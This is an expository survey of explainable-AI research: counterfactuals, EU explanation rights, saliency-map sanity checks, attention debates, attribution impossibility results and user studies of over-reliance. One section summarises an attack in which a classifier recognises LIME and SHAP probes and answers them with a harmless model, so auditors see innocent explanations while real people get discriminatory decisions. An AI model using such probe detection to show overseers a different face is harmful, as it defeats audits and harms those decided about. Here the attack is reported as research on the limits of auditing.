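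Their experiment with law students shows the difference between explanation and recourse even more clearly. They trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam score, using data known to produce bias against black students. They then asked what changes would give each of five students an average predicted grade. The three white students needed a different exam score, while the two black students needed a higher exam score and to be white. Nobody can act on that, but it is strong evidence that the network's prediction depended on race, and a student could use it to challenge a decision. However, a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the ways to change the result.

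The choice of distance measure also strongly affects the result. With an ordinary squared distance in place of the scaled one, the same search gave one student a target grade average of 8.4 and another a target of −1.6. Whoever chooses the measure therefore has some control over which reasons a person receives.

### Explanations from an interested party

A company that discriminates has an obvious motive to hide it. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined one that must let customers and regulators query its classifier before using it for bail, parole or credit. The regulators plan to check it with LIME or SHAP, which both test a model on altered copies of a person's record. Many of those copies look unlike any real record, so the company can train a detector to recognise them and build this classifier:

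e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f is the discriminatory classifier and ψ is a harmless one. Real people get decisions from f, but the explanation is based mostly on the outputs of ψ.

The researchers made f as discriminatory as possible. On 6,172 COMPAS records, it labelled every African American defendant high-risk and everyone else low-risk. They built similar classifiers that used race for crime rates in American communities and gender for German credit records. In the simplest version of the attack, ψ relied on one decoy input, which was unrelated to race in the first two datasets and was an existing loan variable in the third. The table shows how often race or gender was no longer ranked first in the explanations of new cases, and how often the disguised classifier still made the same decision as f.

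| Dataset | LIME fooled | Same decisions (LIME attack) | SHAP fooled | Same decisions (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 100% | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and crime | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit | 91% | 100% | 85% | 80% |

In one COMPAS case, the attack changed LIME's weight for race from −0.42 to zero and gave the decoy a weight of 0.42. Attacks were less effective against SHAP. Keeping race out of SHAP's explanations changed some of the real decisions, and with two decoys the attack succeeded in only 67 percent of COMPAS cases. An attack designed for LIME did not work against SHAP.

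These classifiers were crude, and a regulator with records of the actual decisions would have caught them easily by noticing that the COMPAS version labelled defendants purely by race. The attack works on a regulator who relies on explanations instead of counting outcomes, even one who can run the explanation method independently. A company that produces the explanations itself has easier options, such as trying several methods and publishing the most flattering result. An explanation from an interested party is therefore weak evidence of fairness unless someone else can check it against the decisions or inspect the model.

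*Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) listed the principle that developers should not use these techniques to mislead people, but said the field had yet to turn such principles into practices that outsiders could verify. In 2025, *SHLIME* was still proposing technical defences against the attack.

### Where the right stands now

Interpretability teams at frontier laboratories seldom work on explanations for refused applicants, but the demand for such explanations has grown stronger in European law. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. When the customer asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting", and sent her information suggesting that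 her credit was very good.

The case reached the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, that the GDPR provides "a genuine right to an explanation". The Court based the right on Article 15, as Selbst and Powles had, and used Recital 71 to interpret it. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. In interpretability terms, the explanation has to be faithful as well as understandable. Providing a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have led to a different result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

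Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company must show allegedly secret information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the customer may see. This lets someone outside the company check the explanation. A 2023 judgment had already stopped credit agencies from arguing that only their clients make decisions. A credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

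Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation, which applies even when the decision is not fully automated. It covers decisions that rely on certain high-risk systems, including many used for credit, employment and law enforcement, if those decisions have legal or similarly serious effects. The affected person can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The compliance guide *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that this duty falls on the organisation using the system, not on the company that built it.

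The Act generally applies from 2 August 2026 under *Article 113*, as amended in July 2026. The amendment postponed the main rules for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, partly because technical standards were late, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, so read literally, it has applied since August 2026. But the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so it is unclear how much a person can demand under Article 86 before December 2027. Until then, someone refused credit by a fully automated system has a firmer claim under the GDPR.

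## Did the explanations describe what the models really did?

The Court of Justice wanted people to learn the procedure a company had "actually applied". Checking that requires a way to compare an explanation with the model, and early papers rarely had a good one. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that evaluation mostly relied on a feeling that "you'll know it when you see it". They sorted the possible tests into three levels:

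- **Application-grounded:** experts do the real task, or part of it, with the explanations in front of them. Doctors might make diagnoses while researchers count the errors they catch. The comparison should include explanations written by other people.
- **Human-grounded:** ordinary people do a simplified task. They might pick the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or work out what would have to change for the output to change.
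- **Functionally grounded:** nobody takes part. Researchers calculate a formal measure that stands in for quality, such as how few inputs a model uses.

Tests without people cost the least, but they work only if the measure is a good proxy. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought they were best suited to cases where human experiments had already validated the measure, the method was still immature, or human experiments would be unethical. They also wanted the levels of evaluation to inform one another, so that a better score on a formal measure would mean better results in a real hospital or bank. Most of the tests that damaged the reputation of feature attribution needed no participants, and their designers had good reason to leave people out.

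### Faithful or merely convincing

An explanation can seem plausible to people without being faithful to what the model computed. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argued that people who rate explanations are rating plausibility, because they cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation. Anyone who could tell whether it matched the computation would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

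Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do harm. Jacovi and Goldberg gave the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation shows how the model reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind here, because the judge has no reason to doubt it.

Even when an experiment shows that explanations help people with a real task, the explanations may not be faithful to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg imagined a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, reject the odd ones and make better decisions, although the highlights revealed nothing about how the model reached its answers. This system would do well in an application-grounded test,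 which measures whether explanations are useful, so researchers need a different kind of test to find out whether they are faithful.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, designed a test that needs no correct explanation to compare against. It checks whether a saliency map depends on what the network has learned:

1. Compute a saliency map for a photograph, using a trained network.
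2. Replace the weights in the layer nearest the output with random numbers.
3. Compute the map again for the same photograph.
4. Scramble the next layer as well, and repeat until every layer is random.
5. Compare each new map with the original.

Fully scrambling a network erases what it learned, so a map that describes the trained network should change a great deal. The researchers compared the maps by eye and with several measures, including rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels' importance in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

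Plain gradients, the basis of the original saliency maps, passed the test, as did GradCAM, which makes a coarser map from the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which modifies the gradient method by discarding negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps barely changed even when every weight was random. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's map by GradCAM's, also failed.

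The result for Integrated Gradients was mixed. This method adds up gradients while a blank image gradually turns into the real one:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(b + α(x − b)) / ∂xᵢ dα

Here x is the photograph, b is the blank image, S is the class score, and α runs from 0 (blank) to 1 (the full photograph). After the researchers scrambled the top layers, the positive and negative scores were unrelated to the original ones, but a viewer could still make out the bird in the map. This is because the method multiplies the gradients by (xᵢ − bᵢ). If b is black, that factor is the photograph itself, so the bird's shape appears even when the gradients are noise.

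In a companion test, the researchers shuffled the labels on a set of training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95 percent of them. The network did no better than chance on new images. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as evidence for the network's answer, and the researchers thought an analyst could easily mistake the Integrated Gradients map for a legitimate one.

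The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that marks sharp boundaries without using a trained model. People expect a bird classifier to use the bird's outline, so a map of edges will seem right to them whatever the network is doing.

A map that passes the test depends on the weights but can still misrepresent them. Failing the test may not be conclusive either, since *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reported that the results depend on the images and the task. It used images that each contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate networks to name one or the other. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network was trained to name, and so passed. It is therefore too strong to say that the method ignores the network altogether, but a user looking at an ordinary photograph still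 can't tell how much of the map comes from the network.

### Removing pixels and retraining

A more demanding test is whether the pixels that a map marks as important really matter. The obvious approach is to blank them out and measure how far the network's accuracy falls. But the network was not trained on images full of blanks, so its accuracy may fall even if the missing pixels carried no information.

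In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this problem is. Their network correctly classified 76.7 percent of images in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. When they replaced a random 90 percent of each image's pixels with the average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. When they trained new networks from scratch on images altered in the same way, accuracy recovered to 63.5 percent, so most of the original drop had occurred because the altered images were unfamiliar to the network.

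Their method, remove-and-retrain, therefore deletes the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest from every training and test image, trains new networks on what is left, and measures their accuracy. A better ranking should cause a larger drop in accuracy. For comparison, the researchers also deleted pixels at random. They removed between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels, trained five networks for each setting, and repeated the experiment on photographs of birds and of food.

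Gradients, guided backpropagation and Integrated Gradients all did worse than random deletion. The new networks lost less accuracy without the pixels these methods ranked as most important than without randomly chosen ones, at every level of deletion and on all three datasets. SmoothGrad, which averages the maps for several noisy copies of an image, did not help. Its variants SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the values before averaging them, and VarGrad, which uses their variance, did far better than random deletion. Hooker and colleagues could not fully explain why.

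Plain gradients thus passed the scrambling test but failed this one. These results are consistent because a map can change whenever the network changes and still highlight the wrong pixels.

Remove-and-retrain has its own weakness, which Hooker and colleagues acknowledged. The retrained network is not the one the map was supposed to explain, and it may learn to use information that the original ignored, such as neighbouring pixels that repeat what the deleted ones contained. The test also seems to reward blurry maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), researchers found that GradCAM scored slightly better than their own method. They suspected that its smoothness was the reason, so they smoothed their own maps, and their score rose to match. Smoothing adds no information about the network, so the score cannot have risen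 because the maps became more faithful. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reported a persistent "blurriness bias" in the test, which many researchers had adopted by then.

### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers who worked with text had an explanation that seemed to come free with the model. Many of their networks used attention, which gives each word a weight and combines the words accordingly:

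h = Σₜ αₜ hₜ

Here hₜ is the network's internal representation of word t, and αₜ is its attention weight. The weights add up to 1, and the network bases its answer on h. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map over the text and at least suggested that the darkest words had caused the answer.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested that suggestion on recurrent networks, which read a text word by word. They first compared attention with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, and the change in the output when they deleted the word. For film reviews, the average rank correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37, compared with about 0.65 in a simpler network that processed each word separately. They suspected that the recurrent networks lowered the correlation by mixing information between words, so that the weight on "waste"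 also reflects information from the words around it.

Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while leaving the rest of the network alone. In one negative review, the network had put most of its attention on "waste". They found different weights that concentrated on "was" and gave practically the same prediction. Shuffling the weights at random typically moved the prediction by only 0.006. They found such alternative weights for many texts in all their datasets. There were exceptions, notably the hospital notes of patients whom a network had identified as diabetic. A few telling words determined those predictions, and moving attention away from those words changed the answer.

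Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but disputed the experiments with altered weights. The parts of a network that compute its attention weights are trained together with the rest of it. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the rest of the network and searched for new ones separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation may still be good even if another one exists.

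They proposed several better tests. In one, they forced the network to pay equal attention to every word. This barely changed performance on two news datasets, so the learned attention weights could explain little there. They also trained the same network from different random starting points to see how much its attention varied from that alone. In another test, they gave the recurrent network's attention weights to a simple network that saw each word in isolation. On film reviews, the simple network's F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.905 with the recurrent network's weights. The recurrent network's weights evidently contained information about which words matter.

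Finally, they trained whole networks to copy the original's predictions while paying attention to different words. This worked, although the attention weights differed less from the original's than those Jain and Wallace had found. But when they gave the new networks' attention weights to the simple network, its score on film reviews dropped to 0.700. Its score also dropped on two of the other three datasets.

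The two sides disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter confirmed that a network can reach the same answers with different attention, and warned researchers against treating attention as the one faithful account of a decision. They thought attention could still provide a plausible explanation and a partial view of the network's workings. It is uncertain how far the finding about different attention extends. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reported that the method for training alternative networks failed on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another.

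Jacovi and Goldberg noticed that researchers in these disputes kept finding counterexamples and declaring methods unfaithful. They considered this unproductive because every explanation simplifies, so somebody will always find an input on which it goes wrong. They wanted researchers to measure how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs, so that users could decide whether it was faithful enough for their purpose.

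### When methods disagree

Without such measures, people who used several methods had no good way to choose between them. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan under one method and towards approving it under another.

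The researchers then compared six methods, including LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, on four datasets and found that agreement varied widely. On photographs divided into patches, LIME and SHAP ranked the patches very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90. On single pixels, the correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. For a network that sorted news stories by topic, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position.

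The methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, because they measure different things. In the invented lender's three-fact formula, each late payment subtracts 40 points, so a gradient ranks late payments as the most important fact. But if the average applicant also has two late payments, SHAP gives the refused applicant's late payments a value of zero, since they do not set her apart from the average. Both answers are correct, but a loan officer who sees only two conflicting bar charts would need to know what each method measures to choose between them.

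Few people seem to choose on that basis. In a follow-up study, Krishna and colleagues showed about 25 researchers and engineers pairs of conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. The study was small, but its participants should have been better able than most to give a reason.

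### What SHAP cannot establish

SHAP's main appeal was its mathematical properties. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that two of these properties, completeness and linearity, make SHAP unreliable for some of its most common uses. The theorem also applies to every other attribution method with both properties, including Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a set of comparison cases, called the baseline. A method is linear if it treats each function separately when a model adds up a separate function of each input.

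To illustrate the problem, suppose three lenders score applicants only on their debt ratio, and the five ratios below are equally common. Because there is only one input, completeness requires its attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. The last column gives this attribution for an applicant with a ratio of 30 percent.

| | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | Average | Attribution at 30% |
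|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 690 | 550 | 510 | 470 | 430 | 530 | −20 |
| Lender B | 690 | 470 | 510 | 550 | 430 | 530 | −20 |
| Lender C | 590 | 550 | 510 | 470 | 330 | 490 | +20 |

To reach the score of 550 she needs, the applicant should reduce her debt ratio to 20 percent at lender A but increase it to 40 percent at lender B, yet her attribution is −20 at both. Lenders A and C give matching scores to her and to everyone with a similar ratio, but her attribution is negative at A and positive at C because the two lenders score people with very high or very low debt differently.

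The theorem generalises this under two assumptions. First, the input can take a range of values around the applicant's own, and the baseline includes some cases outside the range she is asking about. Second, the model could be any member of a rich family, meaning that for each model in the family, there are others that do the same near the applicant but follow various simple straight-line patterns further away. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

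Now suppose someone uses only the attribution to decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near the applicant, such as "more debt raises the score" and "more debt lowers it". Call the worst-case chance of correctly recognising one description the sensitivity, and the worst-case chance of correctly recognising the other the specificity. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

The attribution alone cannot guarantee better results than a coin flip in determining whether to raise or lower an input, or whether the model uses that input at all. The second question matters in medicine. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an entry requirement had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that is not valid in general.

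Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether their worst-case result, which covered all possible models, applied to the kinds of networks people actually train. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing at identifying both which direction to move an input and which inputs the network was sensitive to. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did better on tabular data, but on images every method was about as good as guessing.

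The theorem does not rule out every use of attributions. They describe linear models correctly, and gradients are reliable for very small changes. Someone who knows more about the model than its attributions may also be able to exclude the troublesome cases. The most practical alternative is to run the model repeatedly. The applicant could ask each lender to score her with a debt ratio of 20 percent and again with 40 percent, which would answer her question. This takes more computation, and she has to know what she wants to find out, which Lipton had already called for in 2016. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proved that attributions to single inputs can fail even for very simple functions when the inputs are correlated, but that attributions to groups of inputs can succeed.

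### Where attribution methods stood

Many researchers had already lost confidence before the disagreement study and the theorem appeared. Around 2020, interpretability in computer vision still mostly meant saliency maps. Christopher Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" that year to distinguish his study of networks' internal circuits from saliency methods, which were attracting growing scepticism, according to Saphra and Wiegreffe's *Mechanistic?* (2024). Mechanistic interpretability researchers still publish attention maps, but they more often back them up with experiments that alter the network and observe the effect.

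People elsewhere continued to use attribution methods. Bilodeau and colleagues list uses in intensive-care alerts, cancer diagnosis and predicting how chemicals bind. These tests don't show that such uses are worthless. If an attribution map suggests that a classifier relies on snow, an engineer can test it on new photographs without snow, so a faulty map wastes only an afternoon. A doctor who acts on an attribution for one patient usually has no similar way to check it.

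The scrambling test became a routine part of proposing a new method. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to their own maps. Other researchers later used randomised networks to check sparse autoencoders, one of the main tools of mechanistic interpretability.

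## Did the explanations help people?

An explanation can match a model exactly and still be useless to the person reading it. Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science to find out what people expect from explanations. He thought most explainable AI researchers relied on their own intuitions about good explanations, and that the experts who understand a model best are badly placed to judge what will help everyone else.

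His main finding was that explanations are contrastive. People who ask why something happened usually want to know why it happened instead of something else. Suppose the refused applicant, who scored 510, asks why the invented lender turned her down but approved her brother, who scored 590. Their accounts and debt are the same, but he has no late payments, so her late payments explain the difference. If she instead asks why the lender refused her now but approved her a year ago, the answer is that her debt ratio has risen from 5 to 30 percent. She already had both late payments then, and her accounts averaged four years, so she scored 600 + 40 − 10 − 80 = 550. Both explanations are true of the same decision, but each answers only one of her questions.

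Contrastive explanations are also easier to give. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, pointed out that the explainer needs to know only the difference between the two cases, not every cause of the outcome. SHAP also makes a comparison, but usually between an applicant and the average applicant, which may not be the comparison she wanted.

Miller also found that people explain an event by selecting a few of its causes rather than listing them all. In his example, a program labels a picture as a spider and not a beetle. The animal's eight legs are enough to explain the label, since a beetle has six, even though the eyes and wings also differ. People also prefer explanations that cite causes to ones that cite statistics, and they fit an explanation to what they think the listener already knows.

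The work Miller drew on is mostly about how people explain things to one another. It is good evidence of which explanations people find natural and satisfying, but an experiment is needed to find out whether an explanation helps anyone use a model.

### Visible models and odd apartments

Many researchers assumed that people would work better with a small model they could see. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments, with hypotheses registered in advance, in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). In total, 3,800 online workers estimated New York apartment prices, most with a model's help. In the main comparison, the model used either two facts (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and participants saw either its whole formula or only its predictions. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, so any difference in behaviour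 came from how the researchers presented the model.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. Those with a model practised on ten apartments. For each of twelve more, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. As expected, people who saw the two-fact formula were best at guessing the model's predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed those predictions no more closely than people with the hidden eight-fact model did. They should have followed the predictions more closely, because on average the model was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

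The last two apartments were included to test whether people would catch the model's mistakes. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American median, gave the same result. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the visible formula had overloaded people with numbers and made them overlook the strange layout. They tested this on another 800 people by warning half of them that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. People who saw the formula did worse again without the warning, but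 there was no significant difference with it. This fits the overload theory, although a warning would also help people who had missed the layout for some other reason.

The participants were lay people using one simple kind of model, and an estate agent might have done better with the formula. The study's researchers certainly did better, since they designed the traps after noticing how much the formula added for a bathroom. Similarly, the doctors and researchers who read the pneumonia model's graphs were looking for faults, while the online workers were asked to price an apartment.

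### Predicting a model from its explanations

Most explanation methods are for models too complex to show in full. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested whether five such methods improved simulatability for 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The methods explained two networks, one that classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

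The methods were LIME; Anchor, which gives a rule under which the prediction will probably stay the same; a method that shows edits that would flip the prediction; a prototype method, which points to a similar known example; and a combination of all four. Some earlier tests had been too easy. LIME displays a predicted probability, for instance, so anyone who sees its explanation of a case can simply read off the model's answer. Hase and Bansal used two tests that avoid this:

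- **Forward simulation:** students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again.
- **Counterfactual simulation:** students saw a case and the model's output, and predicted its output for an edited version of the case. They did this first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

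The researchers also balanced the cases so that students could not succeed by guessing the true answer.

Before seeing explanations, students were right about 63 percent of the time on film reviews and 71 percent on income. LIME raised their accuracy on income by 11 percentage points, plus or minus about 9. The prototype method raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points, with similar uncertainty. No other improvement was clear. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and if none of the methods worked, about one would be expected to pass their threshold by chance, so the two successes need to be replicated. The study was also too small to rule out modest benefits from the other methods.

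One failure illustrates Miller's point about contrast. The network had classified a review as positive, and Anchor's whole explanation was the word "bittersweet". The students had to predict whether the classification would change after the review was edited to replace "bittersweet" with "teary" and make other changes. It did change, but the students could not infer that from a rule about reviews containing "bittersweet". Across all the methods, only 7 of 13 answers to this item were correct.

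The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's prediction. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted the model's output more accurately when they rated the explanations higher, though they could not rule out a link. The combined explanations were among the best rated, but they changed the students' accuracy on the income data by only 0.3 points.

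### Trust and over-reliance

Explanations might still help people make better decisions, even if people cannot predict the model. Several studies had reported this by 2020, but Gagan Bansal (not Hase's co-author), Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) that in nearly all the studies they reviewed, the AI did better alone than with a person. In one, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51 percent of the time alone and 75 percent with the AI's help, but the AI alone was right 87 percent of the time. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will look helpful, even if it doesn't help them recognize when the AI is wrong.

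Bansal and colleagues therefore chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They had 1,626 online workers judge beer or book reviews, or answer logic questions from a law school admission test, and paid bonuses for high accuracy. Some worked alone. The others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, and some of these also saw explanations. The explanations for reviews were words highlighted by LIME or passages picked by an expert, while those for logic questions were short written arguments.

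On beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the AI alone 84 percent. Together they reached 89 percent when people saw only the AI's confidence, and 88 percent when LIME also highlighted the words supporting the AI's answer. On all three tasks, people with the AI's help did better than either people or the AI alone, but no type of explanation helped significantly more than showing the AI's confidence.

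On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The totals hid these opposite effects. The explanations raised people's trust in the AI, meaning their willingness to follow it, even when its advice was wrong and the trust was unwarranted. A helpful explanation should make people follow correct advice more and wrong advice less. Researchers call following wrong advice over-reliance.

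Invented figures for 100 beer reviews, 84 of which the AI judges correctly, show how this can happen:

| | Correct advice accepted (of 84) | Wrong advice accepted (of 16) | Times the person agrees with the AI | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | 80 | 7 | 87 | 80 + 9 = 89 |
| With explanations | 82 | 10 | 92 | 82 + 6 = 88 |

The person agrees with the AI more often and would probably report trusting it more, but she makes one more mistake.

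Highlighting the evidence for one answer can easily have this effect. In one example, the AI wrongly recommended "positive" for a book review that had a negative ending. A reader who saw only the most positive sentence highlighted, earlier in the review, might stop there. The researchers tried highlighting evidence for both answers whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with these recommendations less often, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. After rejecting the AI's answer, they still had to find the right one, which was harder on the logic questions than on reviews with only two possible answers.

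Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, explaining its answer improved people's accuracy by 5 percent compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so they may have noticed the AI's mistakes and learned to rely on it less. This might also partly explain why DARPA's programme later reported that explanations were most useful when a system was wrong. Whether people over-rely on a system probably depends a good deal on how easily they can spot its errors themselves.

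### Finding a fault without knowing what to look for

Debugging had seemed a more promising use of explanations. But in the LIME husky experiment, the snow was easy to see, and nearly half of the students had mentioned it before they saw any explanations. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether explanations also reveal a misleading cue that nobody suspects.

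The researchers deliberately trained faulty models. For example, they added a hospital's tag to hand X-rays of children in one age group, so that a model would learn to recognise the tag instead of the bones. Other models learned to rely on a striped pattern or a blurred background. The researchers confirmed each fault by adding the tag, stripes or blur to new images and checking that the model's answer changed.

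They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, to assess classifiers of dog breeds. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group that there might be misleading cues and did not tell the other. Participants saw either no explanation or one of three kinds:

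- SmoothGrad, which draws saliency maps.
- TCAV, which measures how much a model's answer depends on a concept chosen by the user, such as stripes.
- Influential examples, which are the training images that most affected the model's answer.

The table gives the median ratings. A useful explanation should lower the rating of a faulty model and leave a sound one alone.

| | Sound model, no hint | Faulty model, no hint | Sound model, hint | Faulty model, hint |
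|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without the hint, no method led people to reject the faulty models, though SmoothGrad and TCAV lowered those models' median rating from 4 to 3 while the sound models' median stayed at 4. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods were ineffective, which is slightly too harsh, because these two did make people less sure of the faulty models. Still, a rating of 3 would not necessarily stop a company from releasing a model. With the hint, only TCAV led people to reject the faulty models, and TCAV can only test concepts that someone has thought of.

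In separate measurements without participants, attribution maps highlighted the hospital tag when the model relied on it. They also tended to highlight the tag when the model ignored it, and they were poor at revealing reliance on a blurred background. Adebayo and colleagues recommended using the maps on images that contain a visible cue, to check a suspicion that the model relies on it, but an engineer who has no suspicion does not know which images to choose.

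*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argued that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. It proposed comparing the explanations of models that rely on a misleading cue with those of models that do not. This comparison could show that an explanation contains a sign of the fault, but not whether an engineer would notice it. An engineer also usually has just one model and no sound version to compare it with.

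### How rarely researchers tested explanations on people

Experiments with users were unusual. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced explanation methods at major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable. Of all the papers, 22 percent included a study with users, and about 5 percent included one with experts in the relevant subject. Measurements that didn't involve people became slightly more common, but the share of papers with user studies stayed at around 20 percent.

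Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report a much lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Their database search found 18,254 papers on explainable AI, of which 253 had terms such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. They read those 253 and found that 128 had tested explanations on people, or 0.7 percent of the 18,254.

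The true share is probably higher, because the search missed any paper that described its human tests only in the main text, and the search terms left out the common phrase "user study". Suh and colleagues acknowledged that the search was imprecise, but calculated that even ten times as many tests would raise the share to only 7 percent. Nauta and colleagues read the papers themselves, so their figure is more reliable for leading conferences, though it may not hold for the rest of the field.

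Many of the tests that Suh and colleagues found were weak. Thirteen of the 128 papers did not report how many people took part, and some used only two or three experts. Others asked people whether an explanation was "explainable", or compared it with an alternative that was obviously bad. *InterroLang* (2023), which presents explanations of language models through dialogue, measured whether people could predict a model's output, but only six people took part, and four of them had co-written the paper.

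### Were there good reasons not to test?

Nauta and colleagues collected the arguments for evaluating explanations without people. User studies take time and money, and researchers can rarely replicate or compare their results. A small change to a method's settings can produce thousands of new explanations, far more than people could assess. Testing too early may also lead researchers to abandon a good idea before anyone has developed it. And people tend to prefer simple explanations that match their expectations, so explanations that are more faithful to the model may score worse in user studies.

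The last argument is a good reason to test faithfulness separately, as researchers did by scrambling networks and deleting pixels, but it doesn't justify claiming that an explanation helps users without checking. Cost is a weak reason to skip that check when the intended users are ordinary people, since the 3,800 participants in the apartment experiments received about $7,300 in total. It is a stronger reason when the users are radiologists or judges, who are expensive and hard to recruit.

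The most serious difficulty is generalising from one task to another. Bansal and colleagues got different results for beer reviews and book reviews, which are very similar tasks, so we can infer little about hospitals from either result. Suh and colleagues replied that researchers still test on the standard datasets for measuring accuracy, even though those datasets are also biased, took a long time to collect and may not match the situation in which people will use the model.

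Suh and colleagues allowed one exception, for researchers who use explanations to make scientific discoveries or to understand how a system works. If these researchers state what they have found, other experts can check it directly, so a broad test on users is probably unnecessary.

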